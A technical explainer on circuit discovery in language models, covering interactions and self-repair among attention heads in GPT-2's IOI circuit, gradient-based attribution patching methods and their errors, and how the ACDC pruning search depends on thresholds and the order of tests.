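Groups of heads also interact strongly. Ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the IOI logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads as well therefore made the model do better, both overall and on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

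To account for this, treat the circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as a second. Ablating those 118 with the circuit intact costs 1.44. If the two groups acted separately, ablating everything would cost 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The interaction makes up the difference:

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67,$$

which matches the measured 3.68 up to rounding. The interaction also gives the conditional effect of the 118 heads once the circuit has gone, $1.44 - 2.52 = -1.08$. The same heads that contribute 1.44 while the circuit works push the model towards the wrong name by 1.08 when it doesn't.

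The 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap, about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported. They ablated with averages, whereas these experiments used single corrupted sentences and patched every head at every token position. The 4.75 is a problem for the simpler completeness test, which checks that the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. On the ratio that Arora and colleagues use, the circuit would score $(3.68 - 4.75)/3.68 = -0.29$, where the ideal is 0. The score is negative because the model can perform worse than it does when fully ablated, which was supposed to be the floor. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reported a similar result when removing edges of the IOI circuit instead of heads.

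### Self-repair as a source of interactions

Researchers saw signs of these interactions well before anyone decomposed them. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in 2022, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They had set out to automate ablation studies but changed direction after seeing what happened under repeated ablations.

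The experiment compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The first was the layer's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the logit of the most likely token with everything else held fixed. The second was the drop in that logit after replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it.

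McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the most likely token's logit, and lower it less when the layer promoting that token is ablated. Together the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes.

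Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might cause models to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They could only conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor robust models.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text, mainly a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They found it, but it was incomplete and very noisy. When they removed a head, the model could lose nearly all of that head's contribution on one token and none on the next, and sometimes it improved. They traced part of the repair to the layer normalisation rescaling described earlier, and part to small sets of neurons that partly cancel a head's output and stop doing so when the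 head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Such cancelling produces order dependence. Suppose a head P adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7, so their net effect is 0.3.

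- Removing P alone costs 0.3, because N then has nothing to cancel.
- Removing N alone gains 0.7.
- Removing both costs 0.3.

The interaction is $0.3 - 0.3 - (-0.7) = +0.7$. In cumulative ablation, P scores 0.3 if it is removed first and 1 if N is removed first. N never does P's job and responds linearly to P's output, so the two are not redundant in any ordinary sense. The interaction arises because N can cancel P's output only when P is present.

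Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a good deal of what looks like repair is of this kind. They had four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they turned the signal down in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through no signal ($\lambda = 0$) to the signal for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). A backup that switches on when the core fails should stay flat and then jump. What they mostly found was a straight line,

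$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative: the unit opposes the core in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes.

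If this is right, ablation removes an influence that was already present and doesn't activate dormant components. The evidence is good for the units tested, because lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others to within about 9% of its range. But Ahmad and colleagues chose those units because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. The two figures are hard to compare, because reversing a signal may not shrink the residual stream the way deleting an output does. Neighbouring layers seem to show a related pattern. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) cites a finding by Patrawala and colleagues that layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote, in proportion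 to how much it wrote.

Single ablations still have some value despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in their scores will often leave them in the circuit. Borderline components are most at risk of being missed, along with any whose ablation the model happens to repair completely on a narrow task.

### A pair of heads whose effects nearly add

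Not every pair of connected heads interacts in every sense. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan took the best-known connection in the IOI circuit, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and tested whether a name mover's effect stays the same when an S-inhibition head changes. Write $Y(u,v)$ for the logit difference with the S-inhibition head's output forced to $u$ and the name mover's forced to $v$, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. They measured

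$$T_C(u,v) = \big[\,Y(0,0) - Y(0,v)\,\big] - \big[\,Y(u,0) - Y(u,v)\,\big],$$

which is zero if the name mover's effect is the same in both contexts.

$T_C$ was close to zero. Each of the 31 runs tested one pair of heads on one prompt, with 256 combinations of $u$ and $v$. In the median run, the root mean square of $T_C$ was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect. Individual combinations could be further from zero, and the largest value in each run had a median of 17.4% of that effect. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small $T_C$ in all eight sentence templates. It is still unclear whether these heads differ from heads with no role in the task, because most of the values for the comparison heads were too close to numerical noise.

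Ordinary patching could not have settled this. Reduce each head's output to one number, $a$ for the upstream head and $b$ for the downstream one, with both at 0 in the clean run, and suppose that the downstream head simply copies the upstream one when left alone. Patching the upstream head moves the pair along the line $b = a$, because the downstream head recomputes. Patching the downstream head moves it along the line $a = 0$. However many single patches a researcher runs, the model never leaves these two lines. Now compare two hypotheses about the output:

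$$f_1 = a + b, \qquad f_2 = a + b + 5a(b - a).$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ agree on both lines because the extra term is zero whenever $b = a$ or $a = 0$. But with the upstream head at 1 and the downstream head held at 0, $f_1$ gives 1 and $f_2$ gives −4. Only an experiment that sets both heads can distinguish them. For connections like this one, Kadu and colleagues prove that single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of the space of cubic hypotheses when there are two heads and 71.4% when there are five.

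Real activations scatter around such lines, so single patches carry some information about the hidden term. To find out how much, Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They used the intervention states alone to work out which interaction term the connection would hide, then compared its mean square under joint and single patching. The mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching in 171 runs. In 180 runs, the ratio of joint to single was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen terms. These ratios measure how visible an interaction would be if the model had one, not how large it is, so they are not evidence against the small $T_C$.

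### How both results can hold

The INT of −2.281 for a name mover and the 2.62% change in a name mover's effect need not contradict each other, because the experiments disturb very different amounts of the model. Kadu and colleagues changed one upstream head. INT compares a run in which the rest of the model processes the clean sentence with one in which it processes the corrupted sentence, which has different names. By the bound above, the interaction can grow with how far the rest of the model moves, and changing one head moves it much less than changing the sentence does.

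Forcing the name mover's output also removes the main thing that S-inhibition heads do, which is to change where the name movers attend. The ordinary pairwise interaction keeps this route, because patching the S-inhibition head alone lets the name mover recompute. Let $\hat v(u)$ be the output it recomputes to. Substituting into the definition of $I$ gives

$$I = -\,T_C(u,v) - \big[\,Y(u,0) - Y(u,\hat v(u))\,\big].$$

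The bracketed term is the part of the S-inhibition head's effect that travels through the name mover, so the interaction would equal the negative of that part even if $T_C$ were exactly zero. Kadu and colleagues state that their test leaves out this route and doesn't contradict the mechanism Wang and colleagues described.

The version with the bracket is the relevant one for choosing between independent and cumulative ablation, because a removal sequence does not hold later heads at their clean outputs. Once an S-inhibition head is removed, the name mover already attends to the wrong places, so removing it next reduces performance less than it would in the intact model.

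## Scoring every component against the intact model

Many circuit-discovery methods choose components by their independent effects. To measure these exactly, researchers run the patching experiment from the first section on every component, restoring each one before they patch the next. They average each component's effect over the prompts and keep the top $k$ components as the circuit.

Every measurement starts from the intact model, so the order doesn't matter and the measurements can run in parallel. One ranking also supplies circuits of every size. For example, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use a single list of scores in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit discovery, to build circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards.

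Scoring every component takes one forward pass per component per prompt. With 1,000 prompts, that is 144,000 passes for the heads of GPT-2 small and about 32 million for its edges. Scoring neurons takes even more passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model for a single 1,024-token prompt.

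### Estimating all the effects from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, avoids these passes by estimating each effect from a gradient. Let $a_i$ be component $i$'s output on the clean prompt, $a_i'$ its output on the corrupted prompt and $\delta_i = a_i' - a_i$ the difference. Treat the output measure $Y$ as a function of this one output, with later layers recomputing as usual. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

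$$Y(a_i + \delta_i) \approx Y(a_i) + \delta_i^{\top}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_i},$$

so the independent effect, $Y(a_i) - Y(a_i + \delta_i)$, is approximately

$$(a_i - a_i')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_i}.$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient at every component, so two forward passes (clean and corrupted) and one backward pass give estimates for all the components on that pair of prompts.

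Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). A later component $v$ reads a sum $h_v$ of earlier outputs, so corrupting only the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes $h_v$ by $u$'s change in output. The estimated effect of the edge is

$$(a_u - a_u')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial h_v}.$$

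Each edge's score is a dot product of two vectors that the three passes already produce, so scoring 32,000 edges takes hardly more compute than scoring 144 heads.

The estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact edge patching on a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. The resulting circuits still compared well with those of ACDC, a slower method that removes edges in sequence. The method fails completely when the output measure is the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the intact model's, which some researchers use. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

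### Reducing the estimation error

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching ranks far too low, and found two common causes. One is saturated attention. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, a tiny change to a query or key barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Patching makes a large change, which may shift the weight to another position. Their variant, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In total, the recomputation takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

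The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Say a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1, the total estimate is zero, even though the indirect estimate is off by only about 11%. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer is equivalent to holding its output at the clean value, so a component whose effect later layers normally cancel can still get a high score. The score therefore differs a little from an estimate of the independent effect, which includes the cancellation.

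Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter and measure the highest-ranked components exactly. This removes false positives but can't recover components with wrongly low estimates. To bound how large the missed effects could be, they patch random subsets of the remaining components, assuming that effects within a subset roughly add.

A more general correction keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i$, where $H_{ii}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $Y$ with respect to the component's output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute this term with one extra backward pass, or apply the correction in several small steps when the patch is large. On IOI in GPT-2 small, five steps cut the error on the five most important heads from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects. The improvement was much smaller on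 factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, where the error fell only from 53% to 49%.

Such errors can determine whether a head is included in the circuit. Head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, ranked 7th by exact patching in this experiment but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The one-step correction raised it to 12th.

Researchers can also estimate the errors from a few exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They measured a small sample exactly, shifted the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error and used their remaining measurements to check the largest estimates. This lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using all the measurements for checking. They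 note that a circuit built from accurate estimates of isolated effects may still be unfaithful.

### What an exact score leaves out

The reason shows up if one expands $Y$ for several components at once. Shift every component in a set $S$ by its $\delta_i$, and to second order the output changes by

$$\sum_{i \in S}\left(\delta_i^{\top}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i\right) + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S\\ i<j}} \delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

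The bracket approximates what each component does alone. Attribution patching computes its first term, and second-order corrections add the other. The final sum contains the pairwise interactions (with the opposite sign from $I(i,j)$, since it measures a change in output rather than a loss). Even an exact score for a single removal doesn't include that sum. Zhang and Wang acknowledge these cross terms but leave them out, because they don't affect a ranking of isolated effects and measuring every pair would take a lot of compute.

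The toy network $Y = 3\max(A,B) + 2\,C\,D + E$ isolates the problem. When A and B are each 0 or 1, $\max(A,B)$ can be written as $A + B - AB$. With every component present, the gradients for A to E are then 0, 0, 2, 2 and 1. These equal the independent effects, so attribution patching makes no estimation error. Keeping the three highest-scoring components leaves C, D and E. Removing A and B together lowers the output from 6 to 3, although each scored zero, and the whole loss comes from their cross term.

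In real models, too, exact scores don't guarantee the best circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks. On IOI, circuits built from the exact scores soon recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while circuits built from gradient estimates levelled off at about 60%, so the estimation error mattered on that task. But when the task was to name a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), a circuit of 2,000 edges chosen by gradients matched the full model, and no circuit built from exact scores did. Hanna and colleagues warn that the gradient method may have done this by leaving out heads that hurt performance.

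### Gradients that allow for other removals

The method behind that 2,000-edge circuit is EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced. It replaces EAP's single gradient with an average over $m$ blends of the corrupted and clean inputs:

$$(a_u - a_u')^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial Y\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial h_v},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings (the vectors that encode the input tokens) of the clean and corrupted prompts. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing an output to parts of the input. The purpose was to deal with flat regions: if the gradient is zero on the clean input, it is probably not zero all the way to the corrupted one. This also makes KL divergence usable. Five blends were enough, so EAP-IG costs about five times as much as EAP.

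Averaging the gradients reduces estimation error, but it also changes what the score measures. Moving a single head's output from clean to corrupted and integrating the gradient along the way would recover its exact independent effect. EAP-IG instead blends the whole input, so every component is partly corrupted when it takes most of its gradients. In the toy network, if all five values rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for A is $3(1-B)$, which averages 1.5 over the path, and the gradient for C is $2D$, which averages 1. With many steps, A and B no longer score zero, and the scores for A to E are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to the full 6. These are also the Shapley values, of which integrated gradients are a continuous counterpart.

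This may be why EAP-IG finds better circuits without estimating independent effects much better. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects than EAP's, but their average error was only slightly smaller, and they matched the exact ranking of all the edges less closely. Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs, with no blends in between, did as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. EAP-IG is still in regular use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper, uses it alongside relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a backward signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

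Edin and colleagues set out to estimate joint effects directly. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three places. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. Where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, such as a query and a key, it halves the gradient, which corrects the double counting described earlier. The third change concerns softmax. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient for the attention score $a_j$ is

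$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

When two positions hold the same information, $g_j = g_k$ and their term vanishes. In the earlier example of two positions with equal values, changing the weights slightly to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 gives the first score a gradient of only $0.495 \times 0.01 \approx 0.005$. GIM recomputes the weights at a higher softmax temperature, which flattens them to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07 and raises the product to 0.031. It uses the flatter weights only in the backward pass, so the model's computation doesn't change.

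The table compares these methods on three of the benchmark's tasks, using results reported by Edin and colleagues. The measure is what Mueller and colleagues call CPR, the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It can exceed 1 because a circuit without the model's harmful components can outperform the model.

| Scoring method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
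|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Exact patching, which computes the quantity that EAP estimates, does best only in GPT-2 small. In the two Qwen columns, EAP-IG and GIM both do better. GIM's advantage depends on which measure is used, because it performs about as well as EAP-IG on the benchmark's other measure, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's.

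GIM estimates independent effects poorly, roughly as one would expect from a method designed for joint effects. Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching.

It is less clear that the softmax change caused the improvement. When Edin and colleagues removed the three modifications one at a time, in tests that scored input tokens instead of edges, removing the softmax change usually reduced performance the least. They also concede that GIM assumes every perturbation affects all the interacting attention scores at once, which won't always be true. If a perturbation would change only one score, they think the individual effect is the right one to estimate.

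### From scores to a circuit

Whatever the scoring method, the next stage usually looks the same. For example, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute EAP-IG scores and corrupts all the others at once. In the toy network, ranking by independent effects and breaking ties alphabetically gives these circuits:

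| $k$ | Top $k$ by independent effect | Output | Best choice of $k$ components | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0 | A | 3 |
| 2 | C, D | 2 | A, E | 4 |
| 3 | C, D, E | 3 | A, C, D | 5 |
| 4 | A, C, D, E | 6 | A, C, D, E | 6 |

The best pair includes E, but the best set of three doesn't. (B could replace A in any of the best sets.) So when components interact this way, no single ranking gives the best circuit at every size, whatever method produces the scores.

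**Sign.** A researcher must also choose between ranking by signed and absolute scores. Signed ranking favours components that help, and produces circuits that perform well. Absolute ranking also keeps components with a strong harmful effect, such as the negative name movers. Hanna and colleagues prefer it because those heads are part of how the model behaves. Mueller and colleagues treat performing well and matching the model's behaviour as separate goals, and use signed ranking for CPR and absolute ranking for the distance measure. As the previous section explained, a signed ranking by noising score would discard name mover 9.6. An absolute ranking would put it in the top ten, though its score would still mark it as harmful.

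The sign of a score may be unreliable. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputed EAP-IG scores on ten resamples of the training data. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some resamples and a negative one on others. Dropping edges with inconsistent scores improved CPR in all six model-task combinations they tested.

**Disconnected edges.** The top $k$ edges may not form a connected circuit. An edge is useless if the component it starts from receives only corrupted input, or if the component it leads to has no path to the output. When Hanna and colleagues removed such edges from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges for subject-verb agreement, no edges remained. A greedy search avoids part of this problem by starting with only the logits and repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into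 a component already in the circuit. Every edge then has a path to the output, although some may still start from a component with no clean input.

The greedy search can miss a valuable edge that lies behind a weak one. Nikankin and colleagues therefore replaced it with an integer linear program, a standard way of finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. Let $x_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, and let $a(e)$ be its score. The program finds

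$$\max \sum_e a(e)\,x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k,$$

with further constraints that every component in the circuit has an incoming and an outgoing edge (except the input and the output, which need only one of the two).

The circuits had much higher total scores but were hardly more faithful. Integer programming alone beat the greedy search in five of twelve comparisons on the validation data, across six combinations of model and task and both measures. Reserving a share of the places for edges with positive scores is a simpler change, and it sometimes helped more. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it cut the distance between circuit and model from 0.041 to 0.022, while integer programming alone only cut it to 0.037. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the shared task's final results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. A combination of all three techniques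 was among the strongest entries on the distance measure, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B its distance was 0.45, against 0.14 for a standard version of EAP-IG.

Nikankin and colleagues suspect that integer programming would be worthwhile with better scores, since the current ones may be far from each edge's true importance. They may be partly right, but the objective is also a problem because it adds up scores without any terms for interactions. Given the exact independent effects in the toy network and a budget of three components, integer programming would choose C, D and E. Their scores add up to 5, the highest total available, but the circuit's output is 3.

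## Removing components in sequence, and how the order changes the circuit

Ranking by independent effect misses both A and B in the toy network. A search that removes components one at a time, testing each against what is left, avoids this mistake. Once A is gone, removing B has an effect of 3, so the search keeps B. The best-known search of this kind is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose it over EAP and EAP-IG in 2026, partly because rankings can return disconnected edges.

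### The ACDC algorithm

ACDC removes edges from the full model's graph $G$. Let $H$ be the part of the graph that remains at some point in the search. When we run $H$, its edges carry their normal values, and all other edges carry values saved from a run on a corrupted prompt. $D(G\|H)$ is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token predictions and those of $H$, averaged over the prompts.

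1. Start with $H = G$.
2. Sort the nodes (heads, MLPs, input and output) so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node $v$ and list its parents, the earlier nodes whose output it reads.
4. For each parent $w$, in some chosen order, tentatively remove the edge from $w$ to $v$. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
5. Compute $D(G\|H_{\text{new}}) - D(G\|H)$. If this rise is less than a threshold $\tau$, make the removal permanent by setting $H = H_{\text{new}}$. Otherwise put the edge back.
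6. After testing all of $v$'s incoming edges, return to step 3. When no nodes are left, $H$ is the circuit.

The subtraction in step 5 makes the method sequential. Each divergence compares a pruned graph with the full model, but their difference compares $H_{\text{new}}$ with the already pruned $H$. The rise is therefore a conditional effect, given the removals accepted so far. Cumulative ablation, as the first section defined it, removes every component in turn. ACDC differs slightly because it puts a rejected edge back before the next test, so only accepted removals accumulate.

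The direction of the search determines how much of the model ACDC has already pruned when it tests a component. When it tests an edge into $v$, it has finished pruning downstream of $v$ but hasn't started upstream. It therefore tests early heads in a heavily pruned model and late heads in a nearly intact one.

Working backwards also lets ACDC remove the incoming edges of any head that has lost all its outgoing edges, because removing them changes nothing. But a head can lose all its incoming edges after ACDC has decided to keep one of its outgoing edges, and that outgoing edge then carries only corrupted values. Conmy and colleagues deleted such edges in a separate step.

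ACDC tests each edge once, so it needs about as many forward passes as patching every edge in the intact model. But it can't simply run the tests in parallel, because each one depends on the outcomes of earlier ones. A run on IOI with 50 prompts took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU when the graph did not split heads into query, key and value inputs. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) identifies the number of edges to evaluate as the main limit on scaling ACDC.

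### How much error can accumulate

Let $D_j$ be the divergence after $j$ accepted removals. The search starts from the full model, so $D_0 = 0$, and it accepts a removal only if $D_j - D_{j-1} < \tau$. Adding up $k$ such steps gives

$$D_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(D_j - D_{j-1}) < k\tau.$$

Selecting edges by their independent effects offers no comparable guarantee, as A and B show.

But the guarantee is very loose. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the Docstring task, in which a four-layer model fills in the name of a function's argument in Python documentation. The full graph has 1,377 edges.

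| Threshold $\tau$ | Edges kept | Edges removed | Bound $k\tau$ | Measured divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1,343 | 128 | 1.2 |

The average removal raised the divergence by about 6% of $\tau$ in the first run and 1% in the second. The bound assumes that every removal raises it by just under $\tau$, but most edges in a model have almost nothing to do with the task. Some removals also lower the divergence, and ACDC always accepts those. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.33 after 1,119 removals, $\tau$ would have to be 0.0003, about 17 times lower than the value that produced that divergence.

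ACDC measures the divergence as it runs, so the bound isn't needed to find the error of a finished circuit. It is more useful as a warning that $\tau$ limits the increase in divergence at each step, not the total. With $\tau$ at 0.095, the 34-edge circuit contained five of the heads that earlier researchers had found by hand, but its average logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it usually gave the wrong argument a higher logit.

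The threshold also affects which kinds of component ACDC keeps. On IOI with $\tau = 0.0575$, all nine heads that ACDC kept belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but none is a negative name mover. At $\tau = 0.00398$, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, and the circuit included the negative name movers and several heads that the original study had not included.

### Rules for accepting a removal

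The KL divergence creates interactions between edges even where the model has none, because for small changes it is approximately quadratic in the change in logits. Suppose that removing any one of ten edges shifts the logits by the same amount in the same direction, that these shifts add, and that the first removal raises the divergence by 0.01. After $j$ removals the divergence is $0.01\,j^2$, so the next removal raises it by $0.01\,(2j+1)$. The first three removals would raise it by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. With $\tau = 0.04$, ACDC removes the first two edges it tests and keeps the other eight, although all ten have the same effect on the logits.

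An additive measure such as the logit difference would avoid this, and Conmy and colleagues tried several versions. Let $F$ be a measure that is lower for better circuits, such as the negative of the logit difference. The simplest rule replaces the divergence with $F$ and accepts a removal if

$$F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H) < \tau.$$

This limits only how much worse the circuit can get. A removal that raises the logit difference always passes, so the search can produce a circuit that does the task much better than the model does. On IOI, some of the small circuits that Conmy and colleagues found by optimising the logit difference scored over 15, about four times the model's score. The search removed the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference, at every threshold.

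A second rule asks the circuit to match the model:

$$|F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(G)| - |F(H) - F(G)| < \tau.$$

For the KL divergence this is the same as the original rule, because the divergence can't go below zero. For the logit difference it was unstable. In one run of an early version of ACDC on IOI, the logit difference of the remaining graph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, around a target of 3.55. Suppose a useful head adds 1 to the logit difference. When the graph is at 5.0, removing the head brings it closer to the target, so the rule accepts the removal. When the graph is at 3.55, the same removal moves it away from the target, and the head stays if $\tau$ is below 1. Whether the head is removed thus depends on whether the graph is above or below the target when the head is tested. Conmy and colleagues report that this made runs inconsistent and more dependent on the order of the parents.

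The third rule, $|F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H)| < \tau$, does not use the target and allows a removal only if it changes the measure by less than $\tau$ in either direction. This should keep harmful components as well as helpful ones, but on IOI it recovered the known circuit less well than either the KL divergence or the plain logit difference. Conmy and colleagues chose the KL divergence as the least flawed of the measures they tried.

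### Greedy removal on the toy network

A greedy search takes each acceptable step as it comes and never reconsiders it. The toy network illustrates how this affects redundant components. The search starts from the network's full output, $Y = 3\max(A,B) + 2\,C\,D + E = 6$, and accepts a removal if it lowers the output by less than 0.5.

| Order of tests | Cost of each removal when tested | Circuit | Output |
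|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0, 3, 2, 2, 1 | B, C, D, E | 6 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 1, 2, 2, 0, 3 | A, C, D, E | 6 |

Both circuits reproduce the full output with the fewest components possible, but the first includes B and the second includes A. Neither shows that the omitted component could have done the same job. The stricter completeness test from the first section would reveal this, because removing B lowers the first circuit's output by 3 but leaves the full network's output unchanged.

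Conmy and colleagues found the same thing in a tiny transformer with a built-in OR gate. It has one layer with two heads, and an MLP that computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the outputs of the heads. Both are 1 on the single prompt in the experiment, and the result is 1 unless both heads are off. Using zero ablation, ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the second.

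The head importance score for pruning (HISP), which is based on gradients, found neither head. With both heads on, the input to the ReLU is −1, where its slope is zero, so both gradients are zero. Attribution patching, which is nearly the same calculation, missed A and B for the same reason. ACDC did better, because the one head it kept is enough for the circuit to work. Conmy and colleagues say that there are many easy fixes for such a gate, but that it is less clear which improvements would help most in real language models.

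### Evidence that the order matters in trained models

ACDC fixes the order in which it processes layers but not the order of the heads within a layer. Those heads run in parallel, so renumbering them doesn't change what the model computes. If renumbering changes the circuit ACDC finds, the search must be the cause.

The first sign that order matters came from the induction task, in which a model has to repeat what followed a token the last time it appeared, as in completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Conmy and colleagues normally tested heads from the highest index to the lowest, but in their two-layer induction model, which has eight heads per layer and 305 edges, they found that going from lowest to highest was important for getting better results. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*,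 also describe the order of the parents as a setting that significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of order directly by running ACDC repeatedly on IOI in GPT-2 small, with $\tau$ fixed at 0.00398, and changing only the order of the heads within each layer. (Chen, Yang and colleagues, who classified the AND, OR and ADDER gates, are a different group.)

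| Replacement value | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a corrupted prompt | 353.4 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,194.7 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one, and the full model scores 100% on these sentences. With corrupted values, about half of a typical circuit appears in every run, and the other half depends on how the heads are numbered. With zeros, only about a seventh appears in every run.

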